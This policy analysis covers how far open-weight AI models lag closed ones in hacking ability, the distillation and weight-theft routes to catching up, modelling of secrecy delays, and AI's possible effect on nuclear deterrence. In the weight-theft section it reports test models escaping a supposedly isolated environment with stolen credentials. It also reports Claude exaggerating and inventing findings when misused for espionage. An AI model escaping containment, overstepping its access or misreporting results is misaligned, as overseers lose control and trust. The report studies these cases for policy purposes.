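K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking for only a short time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu said the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. If so, two months of post-training, which is cheaper than pre-training, produced a large improvement.

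*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and counted complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be luck. On this test, an open-weight model had caught up with the April version of Mythos in a little over four months. By then, however, the leading American models were succeeding about half the time in the institutes' tests, compared with one time in seven or eight for these two models on ExploitBench. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, because the testers may have given the models different tools and budgets.

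Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But it also reported a test that is more concrete than a score, in which its researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model took eight hours to combine the flaws into an exploit, which cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of human attention.

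Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The first proprietary model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The company also found a reason to distrust some cyber scores. Its testers planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model used code it had memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original program can find the changes by comparing the two versions. This would not help a spy agency search a foreign ministry's private software, which is not in any model's training data. Proprietary models also use memorised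 code, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the gap between them and open models look larger or smaller than it is.

### How to calculate a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. He counts from the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well as the open-weight model on a general index of ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. For Kimi K3, the lag was 95 days.

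The measured lag depends on the date of the calculation, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated both models' scores. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, Epoch treated it as having caught up. The average lag was four months.

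This rule is lenient because it can count an open-weight model as level even when it is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. So the choice of rule can account for half of the difference between a four-month and an eight-month lag.

AISI's estimate covers only cyber skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones for people with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Both did worse on the range. CAISI (2026) estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro across all the abilities it tested. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch index of cyber ability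 on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
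| AISI | 32-step range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 3 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, but DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged further on the simulated attack. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when new. AISI gives this test less weight because it has few like it, and because a model may get stuck either from lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

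It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber figure has fallen since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year. Epoch's general figure has risen slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range, although GLM-5.3 is a clear improvement on the models AISI tested.

Epoch also warns that its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. ExploitBench is public, so K3 could score lower than its 32 per cent on a comparable private test.

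### Why unreleased models make the lag longer

All these estimates count from the date a developer releases or announces a model, although the developer had the model before then. The full delay before anyone could download an equivalent is the lag between releases plus the time the leading company used its model privately. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for at least a few weeks by 7 April, so the 100 days from then to K3's announcement understate how long its ability was unavailable to others.

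Restricted access has a similar effect. Fable 5, the first public Mythos-class model, came out 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Raschka's method counts only public models, so it would date that class from June. He notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. Epoch leaves out any model without enough public test results, which excludes most unreleased models.

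Chinese developers also have their models before they release them. If Moonshot used K3 privately for as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview, the time between the two announcements is a fair measure of how far apart the companies were. A foreign army that has to wait to download K3 is further behind, because it has no access while Moonshot is using the model privately. If a company never releases or describes its best model, outsiders cannot calculate a lag for it.

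### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months says how old the leader's equivalent model is, but not how much the leader has improved since. That depends on the speed of progress. One way to measure progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. If the leader's horizon doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks

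2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long as the follower can.

If the leading model can complete eight-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, a follower four months behind can complete tasks of about 5.7 hours. If the length doubles every four months, the follower can complete four-hour tasks, and if it doubles every two months, only two-hour tasks. The same four-month lag therefore gives the leader an advantage of 1.4 times in the first case and four times in the last. If progress slowed down, the advantage would shrink.

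Recent estimates are close to the middle case. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results for software tasks since late 2024 from METR, a research organisation, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about half as long as those the leader can handle.

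AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. The models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched all came out before those jumps, so AISI does not treat its estimated gap of four to seven months as a forecast of how long open-weight developers will take to repeat them. GLM-5.3's result on ExploitBench suggests that open-weight developers repeated part of the April jump after about the usual delay, but that result was still well short of the scores the leading American models had reached in July.

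## Copying, stealing or renting a closed model, and how long secrecy delays a rival

A lag of four to seven months measures how long it took somebody to publish an equivalent model. It does not show how they caught up, or whether a particular state could have caught up sooner. A state without access to a closed model can develop the same abilities itself, train a model on the closed model's answers, steal the weights, or use the original through someone else's account. A measure that stops one of these may have no effect on the others.

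### Independent development

In the clearest case, which involves two American companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the British cyber range within about a month of Anthropic's announcement. A month is too short to train a new base model, so OpenAI must have been close already. Keeping Mythos from the public could not have prevented this, because OpenAI did not need anything from Anthropic.

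Kimi K3 is a less certain case. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers pointed to its technical innovations. But according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia chips that US law bars from China and had used more of them in Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot depended on American hardware even for the work it did itself.

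That dependence gives Washington a way to slow this route. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is less exposed because it has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips.

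### The distillation accusations of 2026

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small academic case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and further trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples.

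American companies object to rivals doing this on a large scale and in violation of their terms of use. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI complained about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February 2026 memo to a House committee. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba too, with figures that CyberScoop reported, and made a larger accusation against Moonshot.

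| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Accusation made |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million in six weeks | June 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | September 2026 |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The claims are specific, but only Anthropic has the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

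In September Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then trained Kimi on the answers, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month.

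The US government took the companies' side. The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, and in July Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing K3. The most detailed official accusation is an advisory the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy and that Beijing was probably aware of it.

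China rejects the charge. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson who called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in July. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promises.

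A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) thinks American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

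The evidence about K3 and Fable is mixed. Soon after K3's release, a screenshot circulated of the model calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but a developer can collect such text from the public web without querying Claude. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

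The dates also limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, but must have trained a base model of K3's size earlier. Older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying since before February, may have helped more.

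The agencies wrote of distillation using billions of tokens, while base training uses trillions of words. Distillation on that scale can't replace base training, but it may replace much of the expensive post-training, where a few well-chosen examples can matter more than far more ordinary text. So the fact that DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges doesn't prove that it gained little. Most plausibly, distillation helped Chinese companies catch up faster, but they also needed strong base models and many chips.

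A restricted model is harder to protect when a version of it is public. Moonshot could not openly buy access to Mythos 5, but the public Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards. A rival can copy Fable's general programming skill from its answers and then train its own model to hack. The rival learns much less about the attacks that Fable refuses to carry out.

Kratsios predicted that abilities gained by distillation might not last as companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By November, some evidence supported this. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work, and another source partly blamed them for delaying Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, which had been due that month.

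Chinese laboratories turned to distilling OpenAI's Astra after its September release, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. A company that protects its own model therefore gains little time if a competitor sells a similar one with weaker protection.

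### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model but not the developer's next version, and still needs enough chips to run it.

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a closed frontier model's weights. The nearest precedent is the leak of Meta's first Llama model in March 2023, when someone posted the weights online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. An approved recipient can therefore defeat a restriction without breaking into anything. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios notes. Trade secrets can help a rival develop its own model, but they don't give it a copy of the original.

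In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third to stop criminal groups and many insiders, and the fifth to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's researchers thought developers would probably need government help to reach the fifth level. The scale sets goals for protection and doesn't describe any laboratory's current security.

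One protection is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, copying K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take

2.8 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^6 = 22.4 million seconds,

or about 260 days. By then several better models would probably be out. The limit only works if every way out is subject to it, and it does not stop somebody from carrying away a disk.

The most telling recent evidence about laboratory security comes from an incident in which models escaped a test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in an environment it believed was isolated, but they obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The model mainly responsible was IM1, an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards, according to Commey. Nobody stole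 weights, and a laboratory may guard its weights better than its test environments. Still, OpenAI was wrong to believe the environment was isolated, which is a reason to doubt any developer's assurance that a foreign intelligence service could not get in.

### Using Claude without copying it

A state may not need its own copy of a closed model to get a particular job done. For example, in 2025 a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 tricked the company's public coding agent into running a spying campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign that September. Its targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

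Woodward and Rogoyski describe a less impressive operation than the share of automated work suggests. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check Claude's findings because it exaggerated them and sometimes invented results. Most of the other tools were openly available, and independent analysts thought the new elements were the coordination and the volume of work.

GTG-1002 used a frontier model without paying to train one or finding the chips to run it. But it depended on Anthropic, which could watch its activity, see whom it was attacking and cut it off. An intelligence service would normally hide its targets carefully. An open-weight model on the service's own machines may therefore be a better choice for a sensitive operation, even if it is less capable.

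### Which routes a closed model blocks

| Kind of closed model | Independent development | Distillation | Theft of weights | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government variant on a classified network | Not blocked | Blocked, unless an insider takes out answers | Harder from outside, but the weights are also at the agency or its contractor | Blocked, unless an insider helps |
| Restricted-access model | Not blocked | Partly blocked; approved users and any public relative still produce answers | Not blocked by the access rules | Partly blocked; an approved user's account may be misused |
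| Unreleased model | Not blocked | Mostly blocked; the developer may publish some answers | Not blocked by the lack of a release | Blocked, unless an insider helps |

A classified network stops rivals from querying the model, so they cannot distil it by training their own model on its answers. But someone could still steal the weights, and a rival can develop the same abilities independently. If the government model is a lightly adapted commercial one, a rival can also distil the commercial version and lack only what was added for government use.

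In one documented case of misuse, unauthorised users reached Mythos, a restricted model, through a contractor. Unreleased models expose the least, though developers publish some of their outputs. A competitor can train on OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, but they are a narrow selection.

### Commey's model of the delay

Commey combines all these routes in a single number, the rate *r* at which an actor finds an adequate substitute. If *r* stays constant, the average wait is 1/*r* years, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is

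1 − exp(−*rt*).

He assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for the many ordinary defenders who do not get early access.

| | Adversaries | Ordinary defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of a substitute within one year | 61% | 50% |

If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose an adversary's rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.25 for independent development, 0.50 for distillation and 0.20 for theft, all invented shares. Stopping all distillation would reduce the rate to 0.45 and lengthen the average wait from 1.05 to 2.2 years. Stopping only theft would lengthen it to 1.3 years.

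Commey's main result is that restricting a model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. He gives less weight to access in the distant future, using a discount rate *ρ* of 0.35 a year. The expected discounted time with access is

*r* / (*ρ*(*r* + *ρ*)),

which comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for ordinary defenders. The adversaries' advantage is about two months. It is an average, and in this model the defenders still get a substitute first 42 per cent of the time.

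The reasoning is plausible for a cyber model. An intelligence agency can pay engineers, obtain accounts or try to steal the model, while a water company without access to Mythos can do little but wait for a similar product. Withholding the model from the water company does not deprive an adversary of a substitute it already has.

### Why faster adversaries do not settle the case for release

Releasing a model would end the adversaries' advantage in access time, but it would also give the model to adversaries who do not yet have a substitute. If the model stayed closed, 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of ordinary defenders would still be waiting after a year, on Commey's baseline rates. Release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. It would help small criminals most, because they have almost no other way of getting a substitute.

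The capability may also be worth more to one side. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, release still adds slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders', 0.68 against 0.61 on his scale. Also, nobody can recall published weights if the harm is worse than expected.

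When Commey includes these costs and benefits, the best policy under his baseline assumptions is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. He warns against treating this period as a recommendation, because he capped it at two years. He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Permanent restriction came out best in 32 per cent of cases when he widened the range of assumptions and in 8 per cent when he narrowed it.

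### The chance of a useful head start

Project Glasswing was meant to give selected defenders time to protect their systems. Let *m* be the rate at which they put protection in place and *T* the length of the closed period in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes before the adversary has a substitute and before the period ends is

*m*/(*m* + *r*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *r*)*T*)).

The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the adversary if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before the closed period ends.

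Take *m* = 2, which means that defenders need six months on average, and a closed period of half a year. With Commey's adversary rate of 0.95, the chance is

2/2.95 × (1 − exp(−1.475)) ≈ 52%.

If the adversary needs only 5.5 months on average, *r* is 12/5.5 ≈ 2.18 and the chance falls to 42 per cent. That average is the midpoint of the British institute's four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight cyber models. Commey cautions that such a lag is measured between release dates and is not the time a particular adversary needs.

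| Defenders' rate and closed period | Chance at *r* = 0.95 | Chance at *r* = 2.18 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2, half a year | 52% | 42% |
| *m* = 2, one year | 64% | 47% |
| *m* = 4, half a year | 74% | 62% |

Doubling the speed of deployment helps much more than doubling the closed period, especially against the faster adversary. Even with no adversary, only 63 per cent of defenders with *m* = 2 would finish within six months. Assistance with testing and installing fixes may therefore help defenders more than a few more months of secrecy.

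For a state that uses the model for spying, the expected time alone with the capability during the closed period is

(1 − exp(−*rT*)) / *r*.

For half a year, this is 4.8 months at the slower adversary rate and 3.7 months at the faster one.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how fast Glasswing's partners deploy protection, or how long a foreign intelligence service needs to find a substitute. Commey's own baseline for selected defenders is *m* = 2.5, which raises the chances for half a year to 60 and 48 per cent.

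### Testing the assumptions

With a constant rate, an adversary that does not yet have a substitute has the same chance of getting one every month. At *r* = 2.18, that chance is 17 per cent, even in the first month. That may be reasonable for a theft, but a company that has to train a model is unlikely to finish so soon unless it started earlier. If the adversary always needed exactly 5.5 months, defenders with *m* = 2 would finish first 60 per cent of the time instead of 42 per cent. The formula can therefore understate the value of a head start against slow routes.

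Rates also change over time. The licensing rule of 19 November probably lowered Moonshot's rate, and the release of a public model such as Fable can raise everyone's by giving them new answers to copy.

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when Moonshot published K3's weights, both could download them on the same day. If most actors are waiting for the same open-weight release, adversaries have a shorter head start on defenders than his rates imply, though a well-funded agency may still get the chips needed to run the model sooner than a hospital.

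The routes also depend on one another. Moonshot moved to other models when two of its sources became harder to distil, so stopping one source lowered its rate by less than that source's share. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. If so, a chip shortage slows both independent development and distillation.

The assumption that an actor has either an adequate substitute or nothing fits the evidence worst. K3, for example, finished the simulated network attack once but completed none of the browser exploits. An agency might need a few weeks to find a model for sorting stolen files and more than a year to find one that reliably breaks into well-defended systems, so a single rate for "the capability" would be wrong for both tasks.

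## Whether a hidden AI lead could upset nuclear deterrence

A state with sole access to a closed model for some months could upset nuclear deterrence if the model helped it destroy, block or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or if the rival came to fear that it could. Specialists disagree about whether AI can provide such an ability, but the fear could start a war even if AI cannot.

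*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes how AI might expose submarines and mobile launchers and make missile defence far stronger. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes a more detailed case. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would let the leading state build what it needs for a disarming strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, are sceptical. They discussed the threats one by one in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

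### All the weapons at once

A disarming attack has to disable submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command posts at nearly the same moment. Silos are the easiest to find because they don't move, but their owner can fire the missiles before the attacker's warheads land. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, which leaves the owner little time to decide whether to fire.

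Even a small failure could ruin the plan. Suppose the rival has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it sinks all eight

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

of the time. One survivor could be enough to retaliate, since a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. With a 99 per cent chance for each submarine, the attacker sinks all eight 92 per cent of the time. In practice the chances may not be independent. A new sensor that reveals one submarine may reveal them all, and a trick that fools the sensor once may fool it every time.

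### Finding submarines

Submarines are hard to find because radar and radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The water distorts that sound, and shipping noise drowns it out. Modern nuclear submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI would most plausibly help find submarines by combining weak signals that mean little separately, such as faint sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Pimpale imagines a large fleet of radar satellites looking for wakes, supplemented by satellites that shine lasers into the water. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. He says the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

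Each method has limits. Radar relies on a submarine's wake, which a commander can reduce by going slower and deeper. Lasers can find a stationary submarine, but only in clear weather and, by Pimpale's account, down to about 200 metres. If clear seawater absorbs 3 per cent of the light in each metre, light that travels down 200 metres and back keeps 0.97⁴⁰⁰, or about five millionths, of its strength. Light returning from 300 metres is another 440 times weaker. Better software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if some of the light returns to the sensor.

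Drones searching for submarines have trouble staying at sea for long and reporting without being detected. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can remove foreign sensors and drones. A navy can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

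Cold War history gives some support to the view that a hidden AI lead could upset nuclear deterrence. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. It never became good enough for a disarming strike, but its advantage lasted for years because the Soviet Union was slow to respond. A state therefore cannot assume that its countermeasures will arrive in time. Britain has the most to lose from such a delay because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

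### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can be hidden in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these launchers, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and a model could search them. China also shows its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training the model.

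A sighting soon goes out of date. A truck that drives at speed *v* for time *t* could be anywhere within an area of

π(*vt*)².

A truck carrying a missile launcher at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres 30 minutes after it was last located, or within about 310 after ten minutes. If one nuclear warhead can destroy any launcher within an area of ten square kilometres, the attacker needs about 280 warheads for that truck after 30 minutes and 31 after ten. Roads and terrain would reduce both numbers, but faster analysis could still greatly reduce the number of warheads needed. The time since the truck was located includes the attacking missile's flight time, unless the missile can receive a new position on the way.

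The same formula helps the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast forces the attacker to cover four times the area. The defender can also build decoys, put netting over more roads or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Most of these measures don't require an advanced model. Lalwani mentions the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also help the defender by designing better deceptions.

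### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. AI could improve the tracking and help tell warheads from decoys. But Winter-Levy argues that a rival can disguise its missile tests to mislead the AI, and that decoys usually cost less than interceptors. He says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

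Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender loses a spending race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same. He supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, where research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration 21 to 22 per cent, and the direct cost of products and services 31 to 51 per cent.

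These shares alone don't support a tenfold fall in costs. If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. To reach a tenth of current costs, the companies would also have to cut direct costs by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because suppliers' prices include their own research and testing. A device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. His forecast is possible, but it requires savings throughout the supply chain.

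His proposed defence also involves tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so most of the fleet is too far away when the rival launches. If one in twenty is close enough, the defence needs twenty in orbit for every missile the rival can launch at once. At $100,000 each, those twenty cost $2 million, twice the price of the missile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Production on that scale would solve the problem, but it requires an industrial revolution as well as a better AI model.

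The rival would also have time to respond. Open-weight models have recently matched older closed ones within months, while a missile defence takes years to build. The leader would have to keep a large cost advantage throughout construction. Even a perfect defence against missiles would not stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon or a bomb smuggled into a port.

### Disrupting the command system

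An attacker could try to prevent a launch order rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could attack command posts very quickly. But some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where a direct nuclear hit may not destroy them, and finding them faster doesn't make them easier to destroy.

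Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least certain about cyberattacks. Restricted models such as Mythos have found many flaws in ordinary software, and nuclear networks surely have flaws too. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack early-warning systems outright but could delay or confuse them. A short delay might let the attacker destroy launchers before the order to fire arrives.

An attacker cannot rehearse cutting a rival's nuclear communications on the real network, because a rival that noticed might think the war had begun. The attacker would have to test on a copy, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a secret system. It would also need to stay inside the real network undetected until the day of the attack. Even then, cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an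 attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

### Whether a leader would take the chance

Lalwani doubts that an American president would completely trust an AI model's list of where every Chinese nuclear weapon is, since nobody could test the whole attack plan in advance. An attack would mean firing hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested calculation. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

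Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint. He cites research by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on modern missiles, which are precise enough to use much smaller warheads with little or no fallout. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could make an attack easier to order, but it doesn't reduce the damage the surviving weapons would do in retaliation.

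How many surviving weapons are too many is a political question. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long attached value to limiting the damage. On that view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an AI system that is far from perfect could change a president's decisions. It could also make American threats more credible, or lead a rival to believe that they are.

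### What a state could keep hidden

A rival would notice thousands of new satellites, sensors spread across an ocean or a vast missile defence system, and could respond while its opponent was still building them. It might not notice that an intelligence agency had begun using a much better model to analyse pictures and recordings the agency already had. Winter-Levy says this kind of improvement could leave a state vulnerable for a time without knowing it.

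A hidden AI lead seems most dangerous to mobile launchers, since much of the data needed to find them already exists, and to computer networks. It is less dangerous to submarines, because even an excellent model cannot analyse signals that no sensor has recorded.

This assessment could change if models improved beyond recognition within weeks, because a rival might have no time to respond, as Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge. The leading country would still have to connect the model to its forces, revise its plans and persuade commanders to trust the model. The Pentagon took about six months to replace one language model with others on most of its classified systems, and a disarming strike would require much more coordination.

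A rival that suspects a hidden AI lead may make its forces harder to destroy in ways that also make accidents more likely, such as driving launchers faster, communicating with them less or letting junior officers order a launch. It may also automate more of its response. *Out of the Loop Again (2025)* explains that optimists about automation point to shorter warning times and think AI could make early warning more accurate, while pessimists consider automation highly dangerous. A machine that guarantees retaliation can discourage a deliberate first strike, but it can also start a war by mistake.

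### A preventive attack with numbers

A rival that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone a decisive advantage, but they worry that a state might attack because it believes it will.

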